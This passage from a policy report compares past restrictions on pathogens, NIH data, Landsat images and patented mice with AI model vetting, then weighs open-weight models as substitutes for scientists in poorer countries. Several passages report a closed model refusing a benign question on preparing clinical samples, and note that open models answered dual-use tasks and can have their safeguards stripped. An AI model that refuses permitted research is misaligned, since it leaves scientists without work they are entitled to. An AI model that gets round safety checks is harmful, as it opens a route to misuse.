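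The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 closed this gap. Laboratories now had to register even to keep the agents, and everyone who handled them had to pass a security check. The laws also excluded some people by nationality. An Iranian doctoral student in Ohio could not work with live anthrax unless she was a permanent resident, because the US government lists Iran as a sponsor of terrorism. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people had approval.

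Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for harm to research in the publication record. They compared papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus from before and after 2002. For comparison, they used research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that the rules do not cover. The number of papers on the two regulated agents rose after 2002, but research funding grew much faster.

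| Organism | Papers per $1 million, before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

An anthrax paper cost about $59,000 before the laws and $333,000 after them. *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, so the laws cannot explain the whole increase. If anthrax and Ebola papers shared the *Klebsiella* rise, the remaining increase is 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

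Even these figures probably overstate the effect. Morse points out that the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for, and experiments on monkeys in a high-security laboratory cost far more than most work with bacteria in a dish. Some of the new money had presumably not produced any papers yet. Morse's objection is a good one, though he is not neutral, since he worked for the agency that regulates these laboratories and co-chaired the committee that designed the first rules.

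Scientists' own accounts suggest that the rules were responsible for some of the cost. Virologist Lisa Hensley told Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that getting clearance to enter her US Army laboratory took about a month in 1998 and easily six to nine months a decade later. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades. Still, in a later survey that Morse cites, 93% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

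### Who entered the field and who left

Dias and colleagues found that more organisations took part in research after 2002, that they collaborated more, and that no small group of "gatekeeper" institutions came to dominate. If the rules had favoured rich institutions, research should have moved to the few that could easily afford guards and compliance staff. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports no mass exodus of American scientists, although a few prominent ones announced that they were giving up select agents.

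Dias and colleagues found that new scientists also entered the field, even after accounting for the extra funding. Many did not stay, and turnover among authors increased, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. Some of those who left may have been graduate students who had finished their degrees.

Grant reports that American laboratories collaborated less with foreign ones on both anthrax and Ebola, but the study's own results are more mixed. Joint papers by US and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola and less common for anthrax, though the anthrax decline appeared only in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, where the rules should have mattered least. American scientists may have avoided foreign partners even where the law did not require it, or the decline may have had another cause. In interviews, scientists said the rules had made their partnerships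 slower and more tedious, especially when samples had to cross a border, but had not ended them.

The lack of concentration is encouraging, but the government was spending heavily on the same field while it tightened the rules, and that money could have hidden an effect. Suppose that compliance costs every laboratory $100,000 a year. A laboratory with a budget of $1 million has $900,000 left for research, and one with $200,000 has $100,000 left, so the larger laboratory goes from having 5 times as much money as the smaller one to having 9 times as much. If each then wins a new grant of $500,000, the ratio falls to 2.3. Someone who saw only the final ratio might conclude that the rules had not harmed small laboratories, when the grants had more than made up for the harm.

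A count of institutions is also a poor measure of fairness between rich and poor ones, because Stanford and a small state college count equally. The study covers research in the United States, so it provides very little evidence about cases such as a laboratory in Uganda that never received a sample it wanted from an American partner.

Some losses don't show up in publications. Berger (2018), in *Opportunity Cost Case Studies*, gathered accounts of what people and institutions had lost because of the pathogen rules, and lists abandoned research, missed training and reduced institutional capability among the possible losses. A small laboratory that gives up its anthrax samples to save money may never publish on anthrax again, and nobody can count the papers it would have written.

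### The NIH bar on six countries

The security check on pathogen researchers excludes a few nationalities, but most foreigners can pass it. NIH, the US agency that funds much of the world's medical research, went further. On 2 April, its *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from the agency's controlled-access data, starting on 4 April. Scientists have to apply for this data because it comes from individual patients and volunteers. NIH cited US rules meant to keep Americans' sensitive personal data away from these countries.

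The NIH has barred researchers from China and five other countries from 21 databases, according to University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred from NIH* (2025). The databases cover subjects including cancer, Alzheimer's disease, mental illness, drug abuse and teenage brain development. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reported that one of them, a database of cancer statistics, was popular with scientists in China. An NIH spokesperson told the outlet that the agency was also ending projects already under way.

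The bar also halted projects in other countries if they used these databases and had a collaborator in one of the six countries. This gives a geneticist in Boston or Berlin a reason to avoid partners in China. Under the notice, eligibility depends on where the scientist's institution is, so a Cuban at a hospital in Madrid could still apply but a Canadian at a university in Shanghai could not.

NIH's notice does not give the number of projects it ended, so the size of the loss is hard to estimate. Three days after the bar took effect, Yicai Global's *US access ban to biomedical data to hinder innovative intl cooperation projects* quoted experts in genetics and cancer research who expected it to damage important international work. That forecast may well be right. A proper test would compare papers by researchers in China that use these databases with similar papers from, say, Japan and South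 Korea, before and after April 2025. Medical studies often take a year or two to be published, so much of any decline would not appear until late 2026 or later.

Meanwhile, the policy has become more established. In September 2025, NIH (2025) issued rules to protect human tissue and other samples from misuse by foreign adversaries. In December, NIH (2025) proposed revising its main policy on sharing genomic data to match its recent directives, including the bar.

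The bar is most relevant to AI restrictions that apply by country, and it may do more damage than they do. A Chinese laboratory has substitutes for ChatGPT but none for the medical records of American cancer patients. China can collect data on its own patients, which will be enough for many questions. Cuba would find it much harder to build databases of that size.

### Landsat images before and after 1995

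Landsat is a series of American satellites that have photographed the Earth's surface since 1972. In 1985 the US government handed the programme to a private operator, which charged $4,400 an image and forbade customers to share. The government took it back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A typical study looked at three places at two times, so it needed six images. These cost at least $26,400 under the private operator and $15,000 afterwards, or nothing if a colleague already had them.

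Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, matched about 24,000 Landsat papers to the places they studied. Comparing only the years before and after 1995 would be misleading, because computers were getting cheaper, the web was spreading and more countries were taking up science. Differences in satellite coverage allow a better comparison. Cloud and technical faults had left some places with few usable images by 1985, so cheaper access would help research on those places less.

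So Nagaraj and colleagues divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across. They compared blocks that had many good images in 1985 with blocks that had few. Suppose that after 1995 the yearly number of papers about a well-photographed block rose from 2 to 8, and the number about a cloudy one rose from 2 to 4. The cloudy block's rise of 2 stands for everything that would have happened anyway. Subtracting it from the other block's rise of 6 leaves 4 papers, which the method credits to better access. (These numbers are invented.)

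In the real data, better access to Landsat images roughly tripled the number of papers about a block and increased the number of highly cited papers sixfold. The average block had only 0.15 papers a year, so tripling the number took few extra papers. The method could also exaggerate the effect. If a geologist who would have studied a cloudy valley switched to a clear one because its images were now affordable, the difference between the valleys would grow by two papers, but the total number of papers would stay the same. Still, the number of Landsat papers also grew faster than the number of other papers in Earth and environmental science, which showed no sudden change around 1995.

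After access to Landsat became cheaper, scientists at lower-ranked universities and in poorer countries increased their output more than others did. Many of the places where scientists published with Landsat for the first time were in South America, Africa, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and China. This is the best evidence among these cases that cheaper access narrows the gap between these scientists and others.

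But "lower-ranked" here means universities ranked between 50th and 200th in the world. A university ranked 150th has far more money than a teaching college in Ohio, let alone most universities in Uganda. Nagaraj and colleagues also assigned each paper to the poorest country among its authors, so a paper by nine Americans and one Kenyan would count as Kenyan. China, which counts as one of the poorer countries, was expanding its research quickly in those years for other reasons. Nagaraj and colleagues checked that the overall increase in papers did not depend on Chinese locations, but that does not show how much of the gain in poorer countries came from China.

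The newcomers, who had not used Landsat before 1995, also covered more new places in their papers than earlier users did (3,982 compared with 1,965). This was partly because they wrote more papers, but each of their papers was also 15% more likely to introduce a new place. Outside the United States, the authors who first studied a place lived 3,196 km away on average. The average would have been 5,799 km if the earlier users had covered the same places.

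One Chinese team used the images to study the spread of a disease carried by freshwater snails in Sichuan, a topic scientists in Washington might never have thought of. This supports the earlier suggestion that extra research in well-resourced places does not fully replace research missing from less-resourced ones.

### Mice that DuPont controlled

Mice with the right genetic change can develop human diseases such as cancer, which makes them useful for research. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of making such mice. The Onco method inserts a gene that makes the animal prone to cancer. Cre-lox lets a scientist switch a chosen gene on or off in just one tissue, such as the liver. DuPont demanded that even universities buy expensive licences, report each year on their research progress and hand over a share of any later profits.

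After NIH reached agreements with DuPont in 1998 and 1999, academic scientists only had to fill out a one-page form and pay a small fee to get the mice they covered, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit, supplied the mice. The agreements did not affect knock-out mice, which are made by a different method, or mice whose mutations had arisen naturally.

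*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used those other mice as the comparison group. A scientific paper describes each new kind of mouse, and scientists who use the mouse normally cite that paper, so citations roughly record who used it and for what. The sample had 2,171 of these papers, including 28 about Cre-lox mice and 102 about Onco mice. Aghion's lecture slides, *Économie de la science* (2016), give the following changes after the agreements, relative to the comparison group.

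| Yearly citations | Change |
|---|---|
| All | +30% |
| From lab heads who had not cited the mouse before | +38% |
| From lab heads who had | +14% (could be chance) |
| With keywords new to the mouse | +26% |
| With only familiar keywords | −8% (could be chance) |

(The slides count the last author of a paper, who in biology usually runs the laboratory.)

Most of the extra research therefore came from newcomers, and much of it went in new directions. The effect grew with time, from 22% in the first three years to 43% in the next three. It was larger for Cre-lox mice (47%) than for Onco mice (27%). That makes sense, because scientists had already been sharing Onco mice informally, so the agreements changed access to them less. The 2009 draft of *Of Mice and Academics*, by Murray, Aghion and colleagues, adds that Cre-lox mice gained citations mainly in basic research and Onco mice in applied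 research, where a scientist who had ignored DuPont's terms was more likely to get into trouble.

The Cre-lox figure is based on only 28 papers, so a few famous mice could have raised it substantially. More importantly for inequality, a "new" scientist was new only to a particular mouse and might well have worked at a well-funded university such as Harvard. The study shows that easier access brings in more people and ideas, but not that they came from poorer laboratories. Even if all the newcomers were less-resourced and all the earlier users better-resourced, a tenfold gap in research with these mice would have shrunk to about eightfold.

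Murray and colleagues found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, although companies often argue that nobody would pay to invent new tools if they gave theirs away. But universities made many of those mice and had reasons other than profit to continue. An AI company has to recover the cost of training its models, so the result is only mildly reassuring about AI. It applies better to free accounts for academics, because DuPont gave up little income by opening access to customers who mostly could not pay.

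### Vetting an anthrax laboratory and vetting an AI user

*Catching bugs*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, examines the pathogen programme as a possible model for regulating AI. AI companies have already adopted much of it. The pathogen rules, like OpenAI's, require a named official, limits on access and controls on insiders, at least for the most dangerous biological agents. The concern about insiders dates back to the anthrax letters, because investigators concluded that the spores presumably came from a federal laboratory.

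An American laboratory that works with select agents has already paid for most of what OpenAI asks. Foreign laboratories may have had no reason to do so. Germany, for example, passed no new security laws after 2001 and relies on older safe-handling laws, which require scientists to have certain qualifications and a licence. A German virologist may be as careful as an American one but have fewer documents about insider threats. She can probably get them written, because Germany is a rich country. A public-health laboratory in a poorer country would find this harder, but the American study cannot show how much harder.

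The pathogen rules also differ from AI vetting in ways that probably made them fairer. They are public law, and in 1996 Congress told regulators to keep the agents available for legitimate research and education, a duty AI companies don't have. More importantly, the rules came with a large amount of grant money, while scientists who fail OpenAI's review get no money to improve their security. So the finding that research did not move to fewer institutions under the pathogen rules is weak evidence that AI vetting will be equally harmless.

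In other respects AI vetting should be much cheaper. It requires no physical barriers or records of the exact volume of every sample, and the developer can watch for misuse remotely. A company can also correct its mistakes faster than a government can. US regulators at first applied the same controls to every agent on the list, even the less dangerous ones, and the president did not order them to single out the most dangerous until 2010. Anthropic relaxed its biology filter after only about two months, at least for elementary questions.

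### Price, sharing and substitutes

Free and discounted AI accounts resemble the Landsat price cut, and they might also bring in scientists from poorer countries. But they are unlikely to triple the amount of research, because scientists who cannot afford ChatGPT Plus have substitutes. Until the early 1990s there was no other source of satellite imagery, so a scientist who could not afford Landsat might have had to drop the project.

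The Landsat reform also suggests that permission to share images may matter as much as their price. Six images still cost $15,000 after 1995, far more than most laboratories in Africa could have paid, yet new authors there began to publish. Free copies from colleagues may explain much of this. Nagaraj and colleagues cannot separate the effect of sharing from that of the lower price because both changes happened at once, though they think sharing was perhaps more important.

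This lesson is easier to apply to general AI models than to GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI can hardly avoid banning shared access to GPT-Rosalind, because a borrowed login lets someone bypass the check on users. General models don't carry that risk, and raising the academic scheme's limit from two collaborators to ten would probably give more poor laboratories access than lowering the price would.

### Who gains more from the same model

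Research mice require an animal house, and satellite images require a computer and someone who can interpret them. Nagaraj and colleagues note that in other fields, access to a research tool was sometimes not enough without experience and resources. AI models, however, can supply some of the missing experience. They can do passable programming, statistics and English editing, which rich laboratories already have people to do. This suggests that poorer scientists should gain more from access to AI models than they did from access to Landsat images.

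The contrary view is that a model mostly produces ideas, which only laboratories with equipment can test. AI and equipment would then be complements, each making the other more valuable, so giving everyone the same model would widen the gap between rich and poor laboratories.

Wider access to a research tool can help rich laboratories more or poor ones more, depending on what limits each one's output. Suppose, hypothetically, that a rich laboratory finishes 20 studies a year and a poor one finishes 4. If the rich laboratory has the equipment to test 40 ideas but only thinks of 20, while the poor one already has more ideas than it can test, a tool that suggests ideas would raise only the rich laboratory's output. If instead the rich laboratory analyses all 20 of its data sets, while the poor one collects 8 and has time to analyse only half, a tool that speeds up analysis would help only the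 poor one finish more studies.

| What the model doubles | Rich laboratory's studies | Poor laboratory's studies | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 20 → 40 | 4 → 4 | 5 → 10 |
| Capacity for analysis | 20 → 20 | 4 → 8 | 5 → 2.5 |

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The backlog of untested hypotheses that Codreanu and colleagues found and the complaints about funding in OpenAI's survey both fit the first row. The large time savings that scientists reported for writing code fit the second. Neither survey settles the main question of whether poor laboratories gained more or less than rich ones.

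Models may also make experiments more likely to succeed. Suppose a model raises the share of protein designs that work from 12.5% to 50%, roughly the improvement Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1. A laboratory that can afford 50 tests a year would go from about 6 working proteins to 25, and one that can afford 5 tests would go from 0.6 to 2.5. The richer laboratory would still get ten times as many working proteins, but it would gain about 19 a year while the poorer one gained about 2.

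However, the small laboratory's chance of finding at least one working protein rises from 49% to 97%. The large laboratory was already almost certain to find one. For a scientist who needs one good result to win her next grant, that reliability could be worth more than one would expect from the average. But she would have to pass Anthropic's vetting before she could use Mythos for this.

Local knowledge and data, as well as equipment, can make a model more useful. Scientists who began using Landsat after 1995 knew the places near their homes better than richer scientists living thousands of kilometres away did. A hospital in Kampala has patients, samples and experience of local diseases that a laboratory in Boston lacks, so a model that helped its doctors analyse them might be more useful there than in Boston. Poor laboratories should therefore gain most in epidemiology, ecology and other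 fields where the data are local and the analysis is slow, and least where progress depends on expensive experiments, as in much of chemistry and drug development.

Researchers could test this with OpenAI's August lottery by comparing winners with losers among well-equipped laboratories, and then doing the same among poorly equipped ones. However, the July rules let in few of the poorest laboratories.

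## Open-weight models as a substitute for restricted ones

A scientist who fails a company's vetting, or who lives in a country the company does not serve, can still download an open-weight model without approval. Biologists already do this with open protein-structure models. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as tools like AlphaFold. They therefore need an open substitute for language models as well.

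### How far behind open models are

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures these gaps by when closed models reached the same scores on an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached Kimi's score of 337, and Claude Fable 5 had reached Ergo's score of 323 in June.

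Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag also doesn't measure how much better today's closed models are. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, 31 points above Kimi, while Kimi is only 14 points above Ergo. If closed models improve quickly, a three-month lag can mean a big difference in capability.

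Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, CAISI (2026) and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* make similar comparisons using other tests. CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre, and AISI is its British counterpart. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, gives a separate estimate for computer security. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that used 17 benchmarks, reports the longest lag.

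| Source | What it tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months (Kimi), 6 months (Ergo) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Computer security | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Computer security | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
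| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks is a reason to distrust the shortest lags. A public test's questions can end up in a model's training data, or a developer can tune the model to do well on the test. Neither is easy with a private test, and a scientist's own problem is more like a private test.

Kimi's rankings vary for similar reasons. In October it scored above Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on another general index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But it came 13th in a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions in which people used AI agents for their own tasks (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

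### Open models on scientific work

None of those lags was measured for science specifically. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* emphasises improvements in coding, 3D creation and financial research, which may not help a biologist much. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes another open model, reports that expert scientific reasoning was the main area where the model still trailed closed ones.

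*BioStudyBench* (2026) tests models on work closer to what biologists do. It gave eight models 25 tasks based on biomedical studies published after the models' training data ended. Each model tried the tasks first from memory, then with data and software tools.

| Model | Weights | From memory | With data and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 51% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 47% | 93% |
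| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 24% | 75% |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | 27% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 25% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Open | 24% | 56% |

GPT-6 Astra passed about 16% more tasks than GLM 5.3, the best open model in the test. If it also let scientists produce 16% more research, and all better-resourced scientists used GPT-6 Astra while all less-resourced ones used GLM 5.3, a tenfold gap in output would grow to 11.6-fold. GPT-Rosalind's lead over OpenAI's general model would widen the gap less. However, the test did not include Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it had only 25 tasks, so one more success would raise a model's score by four percentage points.

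GLM 5.3 failed about 19% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra about 5%, so someone who relies on GLM has more than three times as many errors to catch. An experienced group can catch them more easily than a doctoral student whose supervisor is rarely there. But GLM with data did far better than GPT-6 Astra without it, so a laboratory with good data and an open model may be better off than one with the best model and no data.

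For scientists whose questions trigger safety filters, open models have an advantage that scores like these don't capture. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) asked several models how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, helps remove human DNA from patients' samples so that microbial DNA is easier to find. Quick, a molecular biologist, wrote the question, and the answers got these grades.

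| Model and effort setting | Grade | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, maximum | 85% | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, maximum | 85% | $0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 75% | $2.15 |
| Kimi K3, high | 75% | $0.61 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 60% | $0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | Refused | $0.02 |

The comparison used one question, about preparing clinical samples, and the open models did better than Opus 5 only at a higher effort setting, at which nobody tested Opus 5. Even so, the newest Claude model in the comparison did not answer the question, while an open model gave a good answer for five cents.

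The pattern seems to extend to more sensitive questions. The safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models in biology and refused none of the dual-use tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A virologist without access to Mythos may therefore find an open model more useful than the filtered Claude models she is allowed to use. The filters rarely affect plant biologists, so the best closed model they can afford is probably still better for them.

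### How much memory a trillion parameters need

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro for free, but few universities could run it. Each parameter is a number, usually stored in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes. Rounding each number to 4 bits cuts that to half a terabyte, usually with some loss of quality.

Kimi has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Using only some of them makes the model faster but does not save much memory, because the next word may need different parameters, so all of them have to stay loaded.

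The following table assumes servers with eight chips like Nvidia's H200, each with 141 GB of memory. Such a server has about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, some of which must stay free for the text the model is processing.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 14 GB | One good gaming graphics card |
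| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2.2 TB | 550 GB | One server |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | Two servers |

Many poor laboratories can afford to run the small model, since a desktop computer that can run it costs a few thousand dollars. It passed 56% of the biomedical tasks in *BioStudyBench*, though rounding its parameters to 4 bits might lower that score. It can also work without an internet connection, and a hospital can use it on patient records without sending them abroad. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that run on consumer hardware match the best models within a year of those models' release.

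### Owning, renting or paying a host

A laboratory that wants to use the full Kimi can buy servers, rent them, or pay a company that runs the model and charges by the token. Suppose ten of its scientists each give the model two research tasks every working day, for a total of 5,000 a year. Each task costs about $1 through a hosting company, roughly what Constantinides and Quick paid for Kimi K3's most thorough answer.

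The other prices are round numbers for illustration. Two servers cost $600,000, including $480,000 for the chips, and last four years. With cooling, they draw 25 kilowatts, which costs about $33,000 a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. An engineer to look after them costs $30,000. Renting a chip costs $3 an hour, and the laboratory would still need the engineer.

| How the laboratory runs Kimi | Cost per year |
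|---|---|
| Owns two servers | $213,000 |
| Rents 16 chips around the clock | $450,000 |
| Rents 16 chips for 2,000 working hours | $126,000 |
| Pays a host by the token | $5,000 |

Paying a host is by far the cheapest option, because the host spreads the cost of the servers over thousands of customers. Owning the servers would make sense only for an institution with more than 400 scientists who used the model this much. A national research network might have that many, but a single department wouldn't.

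For most less-resourced scientists, the realistic substitute is an open model hosted by someone else. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) likewise points to cheap hosting as a way around the computing power and expertise that open models can require. But hosting brings back some of the obstacles that open weights were supposed to remove. The scientist needs an internet connection and a way to pay in foreign currency. An American host has to obey US sanctions, so a laboratory in Havana might have to find a Chinese host.

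Hosts of open-weight models compete, and a scientist shut out by one can use the same model through another, which she cannot do with GPT-Rosalind or Mythos.

Even at a host's prices, some scientists would struggle to pay for open models. Forty tasks a month at $1 each would take a fifth of a $200 monthly salary, though the same tasks would take only 1% with DeepSeek, at five cents each. Open models are not always cheaper than closed ones. Willison points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, which is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

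### Electricity, bandwidth and engineers

The table understates the cost of owning servers for low-income universities because it assumes the electricity never fails. Where the power goes out every week, a university would also need batteries or a generator that can supply 25 kilowatts. Import taxes of 20% on the servers would add another $120,000.

Downloading the 4-bit version of Kimi would take about 31 hours over a steady connection of 100 megabits per second, and 13 days at 10 megabits. A university needs to download each model only once, and a colleague could bring the files on a hard drive instead. Sending a question to a company that hosts the model takes very little bandwidth, since the text of even a long scientific paper is a smaller file than a photograph.

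Skilled staff may be the hardest to find. An engineer who can keep two such servers running in Kampala can probably earn much more at a bank, or abroad. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a survey of 1,411 software developers about their problems with open models. The most common complaint was high computing costs, at 27%, and this share hardly varied between most regions. But 31% of developers in South Asia complained about a lack of specialised support, compared with 16% in North America. Only 5% in South Asia and 4% in South America had no major problems, compared with 21% in North America.

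The survey covered developers rather than scientists, and its regional breakdown has no row for Africa. A biologist who has never managed a server would presumably find all of this harder than the developers did.

Falling prices help scientists who pay by the token. Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell to about one-sixtieth of its original level in 45 months, or by roughly two-thirds a year. At that rate, the $1 task would cost about 33 cents after a year. A university that had just bought two servers would then need nearly 1,300 busy users to justify the purchase, up from 400, unless newer models let it do more with the same hardware.

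In August 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek raised the price of its models' output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the previous level, the first increase in list prices for a major open model. Because the models' weights are public, other companies can host them and charge less, which limits how much DeepSeek can raise its prices.

### Who uses open models

Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. It put DeepSeek's market share at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, none of which are on OpenAI's list of supported countries. This suggests that people who cannot get American chatbots turn to Chinese ones. Microsoft also found that about 25% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI, compared with 14% in poorer ones, so DeepSeek's share is larger in Africa, but a smaller proportion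 of people there use generative AI at all.

These figures cover all AI users, not just scientists. They also mostly reflect use of DeepSeek's free chatbot, which runs on the company's computers, so scientists who rely on it can suddenly lose access, as they could with ChatGPT.

Traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, measures the use of open models more directly. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that handled the most text there in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. In the same month, an open model became the most requested for the first time. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, so open models are probably less popular elsewhere.

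Some projects in lower-income countries are encouraging, though the best known provide services rather than conduct research. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. In Kenya, the non-profit Jacaranda Health adapted Llama, an open model from Meta, to answer pregnant women's questions in Swahili. The projects needed photographs of sick plants and questions from Kenyan mothers, which local organisations were better placed to collect than a company in San Francisco, and neither needed a model with a trillion parameters.

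### Relying on Chinese suppliers

If American companies restrict their best models and the best open ones come from China, scientists in poorer countries will depend more on Chinese companies. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, sees open models as a way to avoid depending on anyone, because people who hold the weights own their tools and can use or adapt them without permission. Microsoft was warier in its January report, arguing that open models can serve as a geopolitical instrument and spread Chinese influence where Western companies have little presence. Microsoft has a commercial reason to raise this concern, since it sells competing services and is a major investor in OpenAI, but the concern may still be valid.

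Both views make sense, because a laboratory can keep using the model it has but has no guarantee of getting the next one. A laboratory in Nairobi that runs Kimi on its own server does not send its questions to China, but Moonshot could keep its next model closed. Moonshot could also set stricter terms, since it releases Kimi under its own licence, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* shows. China's draft export controls could delay the release. A model that nobody updates becomes less useful as its knowledge of the literature goes out of date, so laboratories that depend on open models need developers to keep releasing new ones.

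The United States could also make Chinese models harder to use. According to Mozilla, the US government considered banning them in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. A ban could have stopped American hosts from offering Kimi and made American universities nervous about partners who used it. Chip restrictions would matter less than they once did, because Kimi can also run on Huawei chips.

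If poorer countries had lost their Chinese suppliers in December 2026, their next best choice would apparently have been Amazon's Ergo, and on Raschka's figures the lag would have grown from three months to six. That is a modest loss, but the best American open model was presumably further behind until Ergo's release on 1 December, and Amazon could stop releasing open weights as easily as Moonshot could. Scientists are safest if several companies in different countries keep releasing good models.

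### A delay that could become permanent

As long as new open models keep coming, a restriction mostly delays excluded scientists. Suppose that the best closed model raises its users' research output by 50% today, and that this figure rises by 20 percentage points a year. Open models are six months behind, so they raise output by 40%. All better-resourced scientists use the best closed model and all less-resourced ones use an open model, and without AI the gap in output between the two groups would be tenfold. (These numbers are invented.)

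| | Gap today | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models stay six months behind | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| Companies release no new open models | 10.7 | 12.1 | 15 |

In the first row, the restriction does little harm, and the harm shrinks slightly over time. In the second row, excluded scientists have only today's open models while everyone else's tools improve, and after three years the gap is 50% larger than it would be without AI. A longer lag matters less than an end to open releases. If open models were a full year behind, the gap today would be 11.5. The lag could widen again, since *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it was close to ten months at the end of 2024 and has since shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months.

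Some delays do much more harm than the average one. Waiting six months matters very little to someone who classifies beetles, but a chemist could lose a discovery if four other laboratories are pursuing the same drug target. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, while open models are always behind. If so, excluded scientists would repeatedly be late to start newly possible work, where the easiest discoveries often are.

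Governments may still want to stop the release of powerful open models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards and use it to plan an attack. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) also describes this risk. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) thinks open models have already made the debate over who may use Mythos for computer security pointless. If the same became true in biology, being refused Mythos would matter much less to a virologist in Kampala. But a government that wanted its restrictions on closed models to keep working would then have to restrict open ones too, and she would lose her substitute just as it became good enough to replace Mythos.
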